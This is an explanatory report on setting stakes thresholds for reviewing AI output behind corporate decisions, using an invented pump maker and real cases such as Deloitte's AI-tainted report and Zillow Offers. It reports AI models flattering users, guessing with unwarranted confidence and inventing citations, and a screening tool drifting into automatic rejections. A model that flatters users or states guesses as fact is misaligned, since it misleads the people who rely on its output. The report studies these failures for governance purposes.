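# When Should AI-Assisted Corporate Decisions Require Review? Stakes Thresholds and Who Should Set Them

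## What a review threshold for AI output is

A review threshold for AI output is a rule, set in advance, that if a decision puts more than a stated amount at risk, the AI output behind it must pass a check before the company acts. The idea draws on the spending limits that companies have long placed on managers. It matters more now because staff delegate much of their reading, forecasting and comparing to AI systems, especially generative AI, which writes text and analyses on request and can also send instructions to other software.

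An AI-assisted decision is one that people or a company's systems make by relying on AI output, whether or not a person gives final approval. A stakes threshold is the rule that sets how much must be at risk before extra review becomes compulsory. Mandatory review is that extra review, which must be complete before the company acts. Here, "mandatory AI review" means review *of* AI output, whether the reviewer is a person, another AI system or both.

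### Four routes into a decision

The mildest way for AI to enter a decision is by summarizing material for someone who has too much to read. COSO, a private body sponsored by five accounting, finance and audit associations, gives the example of a compliance officer who receives a short version of a long privacy regulation in its 2026 guidance, *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI*. An article on the legal site Mondaq describes directors who use AI to prepare board books, the packs of papers they read before a meeting. The reader still makes the whole decision, but only from the information the summary kept.

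A forecast estimates a future quantity, such as next year's customer demand or the profit a company would make under a different strategy. The estimate then goes into a budget or a valuation, and once it has been copied into other spreadsheets, people may forget that an AI system produced it.

When an AI system makes a recommendation, it ranks the options or proposes one. Chief Talent Officer's *Set the AI influence ceiling before your tools set it for you* (2026) gives the example of a company that receives 600 applications for a job. A screening tool ranks them and removes 450 from the hiring manager's queue. The manager reads the other 150, interviews eight people and makes an offer. A person made the final decision, but three-quarters of the applicants never reached that person. Bonderud's *AI decision-making* (2025) quotes a 1979 IBM training manual stating that a computer must never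 make a management decision because it cannot be held accountable. The hiring company technically follows that rule, so asking whether a human made the final choice is a poor way to find out how much a company depends on AI.

The last route is action by software, where the output takes effect unless someone steps in. Systems that do this over several steps are called agents. OpenAI's *A business leader's guide to working with agents* defines an agent as a system that can plan, decide and act independently towards a goal, within limits that people set. Automatic processing of insurance claims is one of COSO's examples.

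A tool can move from one route to the next without anyone approving the change. Chief Talent Officer describes a screening tool that a company agrees to use for summarising résumés, but which later starts ranking them. Recruiters, short of time, then look only at the top quarter, and eventually the cutoff triggers rejection emails automatically.

### One manufacturer and three decisions

This report uses three decisions at an invented company, Corrin Pumps, as recurring examples. Corrin makes industrial pumps, and its staff use AI in ordinary ways, through tools bought for the purpose and features built into software they already had.

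The largest decision is whether to buy a competitor for $200m. The finance team has an AI model read the competitor's contracts and accounts, project its sales and draft a memo to the board. The memo recommends the purchase based on the sales forecast, which is based on a summary of the documents. If the model misreads a contract, it can therefore overestimate sales and reach a confident conclusion from the inflated figure.

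The next is a $400,000 contract for pump seals. An AI system compares the suppliers' bids and chooses one, and a purchasing manager signs the contract.

An AI customer-service agent issues 40,000 refunds of $50 each for faulty spare parts, and no employee looks at any single payment. Together the refunds come to $2m, five times the value of the supplier contract. If the agent is misapplying the returns policy, the same mistake may affect thousands of payments. COSO warns of this danger when it says that automation scales errors as readily as it scales efficiency.

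### What approval limits already do

Corrin, like any sizable company, already restricts who may commit its money. A delegation of authority is a company's written set of rules on who may approve what, usually by amount and type of decision. Suppose Corrin's purchasing manager may sign contracts up to $500,000, larger ones go to a division head or the chief executive, and anything above $10m goes to the board. Boards also reserve a list of matters that managers may not decide alone. The Singapore Institute of Directors' *Provision 1.3* explains that, under that country's governance code, the board tells management in writing which matters need its approval, and management runs the daily business.

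Many British listed companies publish lists of the decisions reserved for their boards. Under Mitie's *Schedule of matters reserved for the Board* (2025), the board approves a register of delegated authorities, including the chief executive's limits, and that register determines which contracts and acquisitions must come back to the board.

The amounts vary widely. Sanderson Design Group's *Matters Reserved for the Board* (2026) requires directors to approve capital projects and other spending of £250,000 or more. Moonpig Group's *Schedule of Matters Reserved to the Board* (2026) sets the threshold for a contract or capital project at £12m, which the company raised from £10m in February 2024. At recent exchange rates, Corrin's seal contract would go to the full board at Sanderson but fall far below the threshold at Moonpig. Even ordinary spending has no natural threshold, and a company that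 sets one should expect to change it.

These lists also contain two devices that bear directly on AI. The first is to apply limits to the combined value of several transactions. Future plc's *Matters Reserved for the Board* (2025) sends a purchase or sale of assets to the board if it exceeds £250,000, or if such deals total more than £1m between board meetings. Moonpig likewise counts a series of related commitments as one. The second device is a trigger that doesn't depend on price. Future plc's directors approve every acquisition of a trading company, however small, and Sanderson's approve any decision likely to have a material impact, including a reputational one. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026) similarly calls for checkpoints for AI agents at what it calls consequential events, which include those with legal, safety and ethical effects as well as financial ones.

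### What a threshold for AI output adds

All of these rules apply to the signature, regardless of how the document being signed was produced. Corrin's directors approve a $200m acquisition under the same rule whether analysts worked on the memo for three months or a model drafted it overnight. The accounting firm EY says AI now shapes estimates, forecasts and recommendations before anyone records a transaction and before traditional controls operate, so many companies can control the final output but cannot show how they arrived at it.

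A stakes threshold adds a requirement that the AI output be checked before any decision above the threshold is approved. The approver may do the checking, but signing is not the same as checking, as COSO's treatment of financial reporting illustrates. Suppose an AI system matches accounting entries to their supporting documents. COSO calls it reliance if management approves the entries based on the AI output alone, but not if an employee redoes the matching, for all the entries or a sample, and documents the result. Similarly, a purchasing manager at Corrin who reads the system's choice of supplier, finds it sensible and signs has approved the contract without checking the output.

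The review threshold can differ from the approval threshold. If the review threshold is $250,000, Corrin must review the AI output behind both the acquisition and the seal contract, even though the contract needs no approval above the purchasing manager. If it is $1m, only the acquisition qualifies. The $50 refunds fall below both thresholds unless the rule adds them together, as Future plc does with its asset deals. Their $2m total would then exceed both. Builders of AI agents face the same difficulty with small, repeated decisions. BABL AI's *OpenAI Releases Practical Guide to Building LLM Agents for Real-World Workflows* reports OpenAI's advice that agents hand high-risk decisions to people, but the example it gives is a large refund, so a $50 refund would not qualify.

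Companies also use "threshold" to mean a confidence threshold, which depends on how sure the system appears to be, whereas a stakes threshold depends on how much the company could lose. COSO describes an AI agent that reconciles accounts and posts an entry on its own only when its confidence in the match exceeds a set level and the entry breaks no policy. Everything else goes to a person. A company can use both kinds of threshold, but a confidence threshold gives no protection against an error that the system has scored as certain. In COSO's example, several people must approve any change to the set level, so nobody can quietly change it to clear a backlog, and the same safeguard applies to stakes thresholds.

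Senior bankers have begun to ask for fixed rules like this. In November 2026 C S Setty, chairman of the State Bank of India, called for transaction limits on autonomous systems and said institutions must know when human intervention becomes mandatory, according to Business Standard's *AI errors could pose cascading risks to financial institutions*.

### Three checks that people confuse

When a company says it checks its AI, it may mean any of three activities. Validation tests whether a system works for its intended use, and should happen before the company relies on the system and again after any important change. Review examines a single output before anyone acts on it. Sampling checks a portion of outputs for errors after the company has acted on them.

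Validation, review and sampling all appear in a case that COSO uses as an illustration. A legal team used an AI tool to extract termination clauses from supplier contracts. The team validated the system with tests, which showed that it was accurate on clean documents but much worse on scanned faxes. It then introduced review by requiring reviewers to confirm each extraction before lawyers based a decision on it. Later, quarterly monitoring revealed that a vendor's software update had made the tool worse, and the team reversed the update within 24 hours. This monitoring served the purpose of sampling, because it caught a decline that neither the original tests nor a reviewer checking a single contract would have been likely to notice.

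Corrin's decisions show that the checks are poor substitutes for one another. Sampling suits the refunds, since checking a few hundred of the 40,000 would give a fair idea of how often the agent goes wrong, though only after the refunds have been paid. Sampling is useless for the acquisition because there is only one memo, and finding an error after the purchase is too late to prevent the harm. Validation helps with the refund agent, which does the same narrow job every time. It is less informative about the memo, because a model that passed its tests on other companies' accounts may still misread this competitor's. Banks validate their models systematically, and do more validation on the more material ones, but even a well-validated model produces some wrong outputs. The kind of stakes threshold discussed here makes review compulsory, and the company can still validate and sample as well.

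The terms used for review are imprecise. COSO's "human-in-the-loop review" ranges from redoing the AI's work in full to sampling exceptions, so two companies could both claim it while doing very different things. COSO also says that companies should treat AI outputs as "claims requiring validation", although "review" would be the narrower word. Its methods include comparing outputs across independent AI models, which is one way for an AI system to act as a reviewer.

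### Who could draw the line

Review thresholds involve three groups inside a company. The board of directors oversees the business on behalf of its owners and sets its risk appetite, meaning the amount and kind of risk the company will accept. Executives turn that appetite into rules, budgets and systems. A&O Shearman's *The Board’s Role In Governing AI, Agents And Beyond* (2026) divides the work between boards and executives along these lines. Business units, such as Corrin's purchasing and customer-service departments, use the AI tools every day and are usually the first to see them fail.

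That division does not settle who should set a review threshold. RSM Canada's *COSO aligns AI governance with internal control guidance* has managers design and run the controls, while the board's audit committee requires them to demonstrate those controls, including "reliance thresholds". Under that arrangement, managers would set the thresholds and directors would check them. Legal 500's *AI In The Boardroom* (2026) would have the board keep the final decision, and a veto, over the company's use of AI, but that would not determine which outputs need checking. The World Economic Forum divides authority among more people. Those who deploy an agent define its task and answer for the results, risk and legal staff approve the delegation, and supervisors step in at consequential events. Mondaq's article lists the boundary between board oversight and management's responsibility among directors'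 common questions, but gives no firm answer.

GRC Report's *When AI Chooses* describes a hypothetical case that suggests why the allocation matters. In 2036, a board approves a 15 percent cut in manufacturing capacity. A planning system, acting within limits the company set years earlier, selects four plants to close, eliminating 8,000 jobs. The system has worked as intended. Nobody in the company chose those plants, although the directors approved the cut and are responsible for the framework.

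A company like Corrin therefore has to decide whether to set a threshold in advance, above which AI output must be reviewed before anyone acts on it, or to let the people who use the output judge when review is worth the effort. If it wants a threshold, it also has to decide whether the board, the executives, or the business units that know the work should set it. Answering one question does not settle the other. Corrin's purchasing department could impose a strict $250,000 threshold on itself without the board knowing, and the board could tell managers to review all important AI output without naming a figure.

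## Why AI recommendations can be confidently wrong

A company that lets its staff decide when to check AI output relies on them to notice errors. That works tolerably well for visible errors, such as a total that doesn't add up, but output that is confidently wrong gives them no reason to check it. Such output is mistaken but presented with no sign of doubt, or with more certainty than its accuracy warrants.

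### Accuracy, confidence and belief

A model is well calibrated when its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so 80% of the claims it makes at 80% confidence should be right. Suppose Corrin's finance team asks two AI models for 100 claims each about the competitor Corrin may buy, such as whether a customer can cancel its contract after a takeover. Each model gets 75 right. The first gives 50 of its claims 90% confidence and gets 45 of them right, and gives the other 50 claims 60% confidence and gets 30 right, so it is perfectly calibrated. The second gives all 100 claims 95% confidence, which overstates its accuracy by 20 percentage points.

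The models are equally accurate, but only the first helps much in deciding what to check, because 20 of its 25 errors are among the claims it marked at 60%. With the second, the team has to check everything or trust everything. But a well-calibrated model isn't always useful. One that gave every toss of a fair coin a 50% chance of heads would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help anyone predict the result.

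Readers can misjudge how reliable a model's claims are even when the model is well calibrated. If an analyst pastes the first model's claims into the board memo and drops the percentages, the directors read 100 statements with no indication of how likely each one is to be true. Ordinary chat tools have much the same effect. A language model, an AI system that writes text, assigns internal probabilities to its answers, but users normally see only the wording, as *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) points out.

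### Why training rewards a guess

Developers build a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns the patterns in a huge collection of writing. In post-training, developers refine it, often to reduce false statements. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that pretraining makes some plausible falsehoods, or "hallucinations", close to unavoidable, and that post-training rewards models for stating them without hedging. Three of the paper's four authors work at OpenAI, which sells such models.

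Their argument about pretraining starts from an easier task. Imagine a test in which half the statements are true, half are plausible but false, and the model must sort them. Writing a true statement is at least as hard as recognizing one, because writing it means ruling out the false alternatives. From this they derive an approximate lower bound:

error rate in what the model writes ≳ 2 × error rate in the sorting test

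The full version of the bound subtracts two correction terms. One is small when a question has far more wrong answers than right ones, and the other is small when the model is well calibrated, as the paper argues pretrained models tend to be. The bound matters most for facts such as birthdays, which, unlike spelling, follow no pattern that a model can learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong, even if the text contains no errors. Businesses depend on many facts of this kind, such as the date a small supplier changed hands.

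Kalai and colleagues use test scoring to explain why models guess instead of answering "I don't know". Developers compare models on standard tests, most of which give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 30% chance of being right therefore expects 0.3 points from guessing and zero from abstaining. A guess never scores worse than abstaining, however slim its chance of being right. A model that always guesses will outrank an otherwise identical model that abstains when uncertain, so developers who tune their models to climb the rankings will end up with models that guess. Of ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

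"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes telling the model to answer only above a stated level of confidence and penalizing mistakes to match. If the level is 90%, a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses nine, and abstaining earns zero. At 80% confidence, the expected score for answering is 0.8 − (0.2 × 9), or minus one point, so the model should abstain. At 95%, the expected score is half a point, so it should answer.

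Confidently wrong answers are easy to produce. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-source model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Web search helps with questions like that, but scoring still rewards guessing when the search finds nothing. Post-training may also have a drawback. Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) observes that it reduces the rate of false statements but makes models less well calibrated.

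This is a persuasive account of incentives, but it consists only of a proof about the best way to take a test and a survey of ten tests. A company cannot use it to determine how much of a particular product's overconfidence comes from scoring, or how often that product will be wrong about a supplier.

*Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026) tested whether GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, could predict which steps of a problem learners would get right. The model overestimated their success rate by an average of 32.5 percentage points, and by 46.8 points when given more context. Its predictions also bore almost no relation to which steps the learners got right, yet they were consistent, with a correlation of about 0.77 between repeated runs. Corrin's finance team might well test a sales forecast by adding more documents and running the model again, but in this experiment more context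 increased the error and agreement between runs was no sign of accuracy. GPT-4.1 is an older model and predicting students' work is very different from corporate finance, so these percentages shouldn't be applied to the systems that companies buy now.

### Agreement with the user

A model can also err in the direction its user prefers, which researchers call sycophancy. One likely cause is that developers often use people's ratings during post-training to decide which answers to reinforce. If raters favour answers that support what they already think, training reinforces agreement as well as accuracy.

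A model's agreement with the user makes overconfidence worse because the user takes it as evidence. Suppose Corrin's chief executive already favours buying a competitor and asks the model how the purchase would strengthen the company. The model returns a fluent list of reasons. The chief executive now seems to have two opinions in favour, his own and the model's, although the second largely restates the first. A sceptical finance director who asked about the dangers could come away just as encouraged in opposing the purchase.

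Models also have a related tendency to judge too many propositions true. *Unstable Intelligence*, an article in Rutgers Business Review, tested whether ChatGPT could predict which research hypotheses the data had supported. GPT-5 Mini was right about 80% of the time, or about 60% after an adjustment for lucky guesses. On hypotheses that the data had not supported, ChatGPT's accuracy was 13.6% in 2024 and below 17% in the later test. A model that tends to judge hypotheses true will score well overall if most of them are true. The test did not vary the user's opinion, so it isn't direct evidence of sycophancy. But the case for an acquisition is also a hypothesis, and the board most needs help when that hypothesis is false.

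### What readers do with a confident answer

Steyvers and colleagues tested how well people can tell a language model's right answers from its wrong ones. Their 301 American participants saw questions with a model's answer and, usually, its explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. The models were GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM2 for multiple-choice questions and GPT-4o mini for trivia. The researchers then paired right answers with wrong ones and measured how often the right answer had been given the higher probability, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. The models' internal probabilities were higher for the right answer in 75% to 78% of pairs. For participants who saw the models' ordinary explanations, the figure was 59% or 60%, so they missed much of the information in the models' own probabilities.

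In an experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, longer AI explanations made readers more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A polished 20-page memo may have the same effect on a board, though the experiment tested nothing that long. When the researchers matched the wording to the model's internal confidence, so that weak answers began with "I am not sure", readers got better at telling which answers were right. Their own final answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, however, because they knew which answers to doubt but not what the correct ones were. The researchers had chosen questions that most participants could not answer unaided. A director reading a summary of contracts she has never seen is in much the same position as those participants, though an experienced finance director reading a sales forecast is better placed.

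In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) tested whether people act on wrong answers from AI. Their three experiments gave 1,372 participants short reasoning puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. Some participants could consult GPT-4o, which the researchers had secretly instructed to give the right answer on some puzzles and the tempting wrong one on others, always with a short rationale. In the first experiment, people without AI got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those with access got 71.0% right when the AI was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong. Participants who consulted the AI and received a wrong answer followed it 79.8% of the time.

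That last figure can overstate the harm, because some of those who followed the AI's wrong answer would have failed without help. It was the answer that tempts people anyway, and more than half of the unaided answers were wrong too. The fall from 45.8% to 31.5% is a fairer measure. The confidence ratings are perhaps more worrying. People with the AI rated their confidence at 77.0% on average, against 65.3% for those without it, although about half the AI's answers were wrong. Their confidence did not fall reliably as the number of wrong answers rose.

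More time did not solve the problem. In the second experiment, people followed wrong advice 72.3% of the time with a 30-second limit and 74.6% with no limit. In the third, Shaw and Nave paid people for correct answers and told them after each puzzle whether they had been right. This improved performance, but wrong advice still lowered it. In the first experiment, people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its mistakes, and those who scored higher on a reasoning test were less likely to. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) similarly found that people who enjoy effortful thinking less were easier to persuade. Readers may even pick up the model's tendency not to abstain. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that AI advice makes people less willing to admit they don't know, even when the advice is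 wrong and they are paid for accuracy.

Wharton Executive Education (2026), which teaches managers, presents Shaw and Nave's findings as significant for anyone who manages people, though the findings come from puzzles, which are very different from management. An experiment that Harvard Business Review published in July 2025 is more relevant because its participants were over 300 managers and executives making a financial forecast. *AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025) reports that each participant saw a recent chart of Nvidia's share price and privately forecast the price a month later. Some then consulted ChatGPT, while others discussed the question with peers. The ChatGPT users became more optimistic and more overconfident than those who talked to peers, and their forecasts were less accurate.

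The finding on accuracy is weaker than it sounds because all the participants forecast the price of the same share, and a jump in Nvidia's price that month could have made the optimists more accurate. The difference in optimism doesn't depend on what the price did, but the ChatGPT users were compared with people who had talked to colleagues. Talking to colleagues may have reduced optimism as much as ChatGPT increased it.

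### The Deloitte report

In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte, the accounting and consulting firm, to independently assess whether the IT system behind its rules for welfare recipients worked as intended. The contract was worth A$440,000, or about US$290,000. Deloitte's final report, dated 4 July 2025, ran to 237 pages.

The department had agreed that Deloitte could use a ChatGPT-based tool to analyze the system's code. At the end of the project, Deloitte's team also used AI for two small publishing jobs: shortening a summary of a Federal Court case, and completing and formatting the citations. The tools were ChatGPT and MyAssist, Deloitte's in-house system, which ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, according to a Deloitte letter that the Department of Finance (2025) later released.

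Chris Rudge, a Sydney University researcher in health and welfare law, noticed that the published report cited a book by Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor at the same university, on five separate pages. He had never heard of the book, and its title lay outside Crawford's field. He told the Associated Press that it was either an AI hallucination or "the world's best kept secret", according to Paoli (2025), in *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Another citation was harder to catch because it gave a false title for a real article by the welfare scholar Terry Carney.

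On 22 August the Australian Financial Review asked Deloitte and the department about the errors, and the department gave Deloitte until the end of the day to respond. Emails from the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) show that the newspaper's journalist sent more questions five days later, this time about court cases cited in the report.

Deloitte told the Department of Finance on 2 September that staff had reviewed the AI output before using it but had missed some of the errors. It also said it had told its client what caused them. The client disagreed. In a letter of 8 September that the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) released, a deputy secretary wrote that nobody at Deloitte had told her department that AI was the cause. She asked for the final instalment of A$97,587.11 back, and Deloitte repaid it. The Australian Greens' press release *Greens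 slam Deloitte's unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025) pointed out that this was less than a quarter of the contract's value.

Deloitte's chief executive apologized on 14 October. In its letter, Deloitte (2025) accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". That is hard to reconcile with the 2 September account that staff had carried out the review under the firm's policies but missed things. The difference matters to any company writing a review rule, because enforcing the rule would address skipped reviews, but not reviews that miss errors, which need to be improved.

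Deloitte maintained throughout that the corrections did not affect its findings or recommendations, which may be true. But the errors that came to light were ones an outsider could check against a library catalogue or a court record, and it is much harder to check whether the recommendations were sound. Even the checkable errors took a while to correct. The department published a corrected version in October 2025 and replaced it in February 2026 to make further corrections, according to its page for the *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025).

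### Why strategic advice is hard to check

Most of what a company wants from a strategic recommendation is harder to check than a footnote, as Deloitte's recommendations were. Anyone with the documents can verify some claims in the memo on Corrin's $200m acquisition, such as the notice period in a customer's contract. But Corrin will need several years to find out whether the sales forecast was right. By then it will have paid for the acquisition, and the people who relied on the forecast may have moved to other jobs.

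It may never be clear whether the central recommendation, that buying is better than not buying, was right. If Corrin buys and profits rise, a strong market might be the cause. If Corrin doesn't buy, it will never see how the purchase would have turned out. A refund is easier to judge because an employee can check whether the returns policy entitled the customer to the payment.

Companies also make too few large decisions to learn much from their record. Suppose a model recommends ten acquisitions over many years, each with 80% confidence, and Corrin could tell afterwards which were right. If the model's true accuracy were only 60%, it would still have about a 17% chance of getting at least eight right and appearing well calibrated. If its true accuracy were 80%, it would have about a 12% chance of getting six or fewer right and appearing unreliable. Ten cases are too few to show whether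 the model's confidence is justified, and few companies buy even ten competitors. The refunds, by contrast, are numerous enough to sample.

The same shortage affects training, because the penalties that Kalai and colleagues propose require questions with known answers, and developers have few of those for acquisitions. A model trained with these penalties could learn to admit that it doesn't know someone's birthday but remain overconfident about whether two pump makers should merge.

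### Better models and rarer errors

Models do improve. In an example from Kalai and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly miscounted the letter D in "DEEPSEEK", while DeepSeek-R1, which works through problems in steps, counted letters reliably. Relying on a good model can also be sensible. Shaw and Nave found that participants' accuracy rose by 25 percentage points when the AI was right, and they accept that deferring to a statistically superior system may be the best policy. A company that rejected AI advice because it is sometimes wrong would have to show that its own staff are wrong less often.

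Rarer errors are probably harder to spot, partly because readers get less practice. If one in five AI memos contains a serious error, a manager who reads 20 a year has only about a 1% chance of a year without any. If the rate falls to one in a hundred, that chance rises to about 82%, and after several clean years in a row most people would stop looking. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) hints at this. Across three surveys, the share of AI users who believed all the AI's results on simple problems were correct rose from 22.2% to 47.8%. However, the groups had only 19 to 32 people, and the share with the next most favourable view fell. People appointed to catch errors face a similar problem, known as automation bias.

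The other reason is that the obvious errors disappear first as models improve. Models now rarely produce nonsense or misspell words, and the errors that remain tend to look right. The invented book looked right to everyone at Deloitte who read the report before publication, but Rudge caught it because he knew the field.

A model whose errors are harder to spot can still do less harm overall if it makes fewer of them. Suppose a model makes 20 serious errors per hundred memos and readers catch half, so ten get through. If a better model makes only two errors on the same set of decisions, at most two get through, even if its readers have stopped paying attention.

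The comparison changes if the company uses the better model for larger decisions. After an AI system has chosen well on 40 small supply contracts, Corrin's managers would naturally trust it to draft the acquisition memo. But they would have learned how well it compares bids, and almost nothing about how well it forecasts a competitor's sales.

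## What makes a decision high-stakes

Few people would object to using price to rank Corrin's $200m acquisition above its $400,000 seal contract. Price is a poorer guide when decisions differ in kind. Suppose Corrin's staff rely on AI for four more decisions in the same month, and company rules require review of the AI output behind any decision worth more than $250,000.

| Decision | Money at stake | Can Corrin undo it? | Who bears an error | Law and safety |
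|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy government bonds on a forecast of interest rates | $5m | Yes, within a day | Corrin | Little concern |
| Dismiss a warehouse worker whom a fraud-detection tool flagged | One salary | Only in part | The worker and his family | Employment law |
| Fit a cheaper seal in pumps that carry acid | $30,000 a year saved | Only by recalling the pumps | Customers' staff | Risk of injury |
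| Adopt a new shift rota | Almost nothing | Yes, after some disruption | 900 factory workers | Limits on working hours |

The threshold catches only the bonds, which are probably the least dangerous of the four.

### The parts of stakes

The size of the possible loss is the most the company could plausibly lose if the AI output is wrong, which may differ from the amount it spends. If Corrin pays $200m for a competitor worth $150m, it loses $50m. But a faulty $400,000 batch of seals could cost Corrin far more than $400,000, because it would have to repair every pump fitted with them. Approval limits also don't account for the cost of wrongly saying no. If Corrin rejects the purchase because the model underestimates the competitor's sales, no limit applies, even though Corrin may have missed a very profitable deal.

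Reversibility is how much of the harm the company can undo, how quickly and at what cost. If the interest-rate forecast looks wrong the next morning, Corrin can sell the bonds and might lose 1% of their value, or $50,000. If the fraud tool was wrong, Corrin can offer the worker his job back with lost wages, but it can't make his colleagues forget the accusation, and he may already have taken a worse job elsewhere. The trade is therefore easier to reverse than the dismissal, even though it is larger. But this holds only while someone is watching the bonds, because being able to sell them helps little if nobody looks at them for a year.

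The number of people affected includes people outside the company. The rota costs Corrin almost nothing but changes the working hours of 900 people. In GRC Report's hypothetical plant closures, the board had already fixed the size of the cut, and many combinations of plants would have achieved it. A money threshold would barely distinguish between those combinations, although the choice determined which 8,000 people lost their jobs.

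A decision has legal or safety consequences when an error could break the law or injure someone. Some laws list such decisions by type, whatever they cost. The cheaper seal saves Corrin $30,000 a year, but if acid eats through it, the leak could burn a customer's employee.

The last part is autonomy, or how far the system acts without a person. Autonomy affects how many errors occur before anyone stops them, though not how bad each one is. Corrin's refund agent makes about 110 payments a day, so if it misreads the returns policy, it can waste up to $5,500 a day until somebody notices. A company writing a threshold wants to limit the total damage from one mistake, so it hardly matters whether autonomy counts toward stakes or, as one could argue, toward the likelihood of harm.

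Bank supervisors, too, judge a model by both its purpose and its exposure. It is safer to require review when any one of the five parts passes its own limit than to add up their scores, because a decision can have a low total despite a serious danger. If each part were scored from 1 to 5, a decision that scored 5 for safety and 1 for everything else would total 9, while one that scored 2 throughout would total 10. Separate limits do mean more reviews.

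### Many small decisions, one error

If clerks handled Corrin's 40,000 refunds of $50 and each refund had an independent 2% chance of being wrong, the expected loss would be $40,000, and the actual loss would almost certainly be between $35,000 and $45,000. Suppose instead that a single agent handles them all, with a 2% chance that it misapplies the policy in every case and makes every payment wrong. The expected loss is still $40,000, but Corrin now has a 98% chance of losing nothing and a 2% chance of losing $2m.

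Zillow, an American property website, lost money across thousands of similar decisions in 2021. Three years earlier it had started Zillow Offers, a business that bought, renovated and resold houses. An algorithm set the offers with input from pricing analysts, according to the court rulings in Zillow Group's *Appendix* (2026). The company aimed to buy 5,000 houses a month.

Michigan Public (2021) reported that Zillow bought 9,680 houses and sold 3,032 in the third quarter of 2021. On 2 November, Zillow Group (2021) announced that it was closing its house-buying business and cutting about a quarter of its workforce. It reduced the recorded value of its houses by $304m because it had paid more for them than it now expected to sell them for. It also forecast another $240m to $265m of losses in the fourth quarter.

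Zillow then held about 9,800 houses and had agreed to buy 8,200 more, according to RISMedia (2021). Spread over those 18,000 houses, a loss of $569m is about $31,600 each. Zillow had been planning to sell some 7,000 houses for $2.8bn, or $400,000 each, so the loss was roughly 8% of the price of a typical house. An error of that size on one house looks like an ordinary misjudgement, and a rule requiring review above $500,000 would not have covered the typical purchase.

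The volume also made the purchases harder to reverse. A buyer who regrets buying one house can put it back on the market, but Zillow had a backlog of houses awaiting renovation, which it blamed on shortages of labour and supplies. Investors who sued the company alleged that it had cut contractors' pay and that many contractors then turned down its work.

People disagree about how much of the loss was the algorithm's fault. Zillow's chief executive blamed the unpredictability of house prices. The company's letter to shareholders, quoted in ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business*, added that the business would have needed too much capital to become consistently profitable. Ali Wolf, chief economist at the housing research firm Zonda, said the pandemic "broke our models", according to Builder's *Zillow to Exit iBuyer Space, Shutter Zillow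 Offers Program*.

The investors, however, say the algorithm was at one stage too cautious. Law Street Media's *Zillow Offers Securities Suit to Proceed After One Claim Dismissed* reports that Zillow missed its purchasing targets in June 2021 because the algorithm had underestimated how fast prices were rising. The investors allege that Zillow ran a programme called Project Ketchup to catch up with its rivals, and that purchasing managers raised the algorithm's offers by as much as 7%. A 7% increase on a $400,000 house would be $28,000, close to the average loss, but the typical increase may have been much smaller.

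Zillow Group's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), which asked the Supreme Court for a hearing, describes the manual adjustments as attempts to make the algorithm more accurate. Zillow's lawyers denied fraud (KSL, *US Supreme Court won't hear Zillow's bid to escape investor class action*). After the court refused to hear the case in October 2026, Zillow agreed to pay $212.5m to settle it (Corso, 2026, *Zillow To Pay $212M To Exit Investors' Home-Flipping Suit*). If the settlement goes through, there will probably never be a trial to establish who was right.

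A limit on each purchase would have failed whichever account is right, because the decision that most needed review, raising thousands of offers at once, had no purchase price of its own. If the investors are right, reviewing the algorithm's estimates might not have helped much either, because people added the excess afterwards.

### Staying under the line

If review takes a week, Corrin's purchasing manager has a reason to order the seals in two batches of $200,000, each below the $250,000 threshold. The best evidence that people respond to thresholds this way comes from governments, which publish their contracts.

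Palguta and Pertold (2017), in *Manipulation of Procurement Contracts*, studied a Czech reform of July 2006. It let public bodies invite at least five firms of their choice, instead of holding a formal auction, if they expected a contract to be worth less than a set amount (20 million Czech crowns, or about $1m, for construction). The version of the study in Palguta (2016) covers more than 45,000 contracts from 2005 to 2010. Because the data start before the reform, the researchers could compare the number of contracts at each value before and after it. The comparison matters because officials like round numbers, so some contracts would cluster around 20 million crowns even without the rule.

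After the reform, the number of contracts valued within 250,000 crowns below the threshold rose by 156% for construction, 113% for goods and 182% for services. Construction contracts still clustered at 20 million crowns in 2010, even though building costs had risen, which suggests that the rule caused the clustering, not a sudden need for projects of that size. A cruder estimate, which assumes that contract values would otherwise follow a smooth curve, implies that officials manipulated about 11% of the contracts they awarded under the simpler procedure.

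Some of this manipulation may have been corrupt. Construction contracts just below the threshold became about three times as likely to go to firms with anonymous owners. Relative to officials' estimates, those firms' prices were also about nine percentage points higher than those of firms with traceable owners. But Palguta and Pertold had no data on the quality of the work, so they could not calculate the overall cost of the manipulation.

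Czech officials already had to value each project as a whole, however many contracts it involved. The clustering is therefore evidence that they understated values rather than split projects up. Understating was easy because the estimate was not binding and firms could bid above it.

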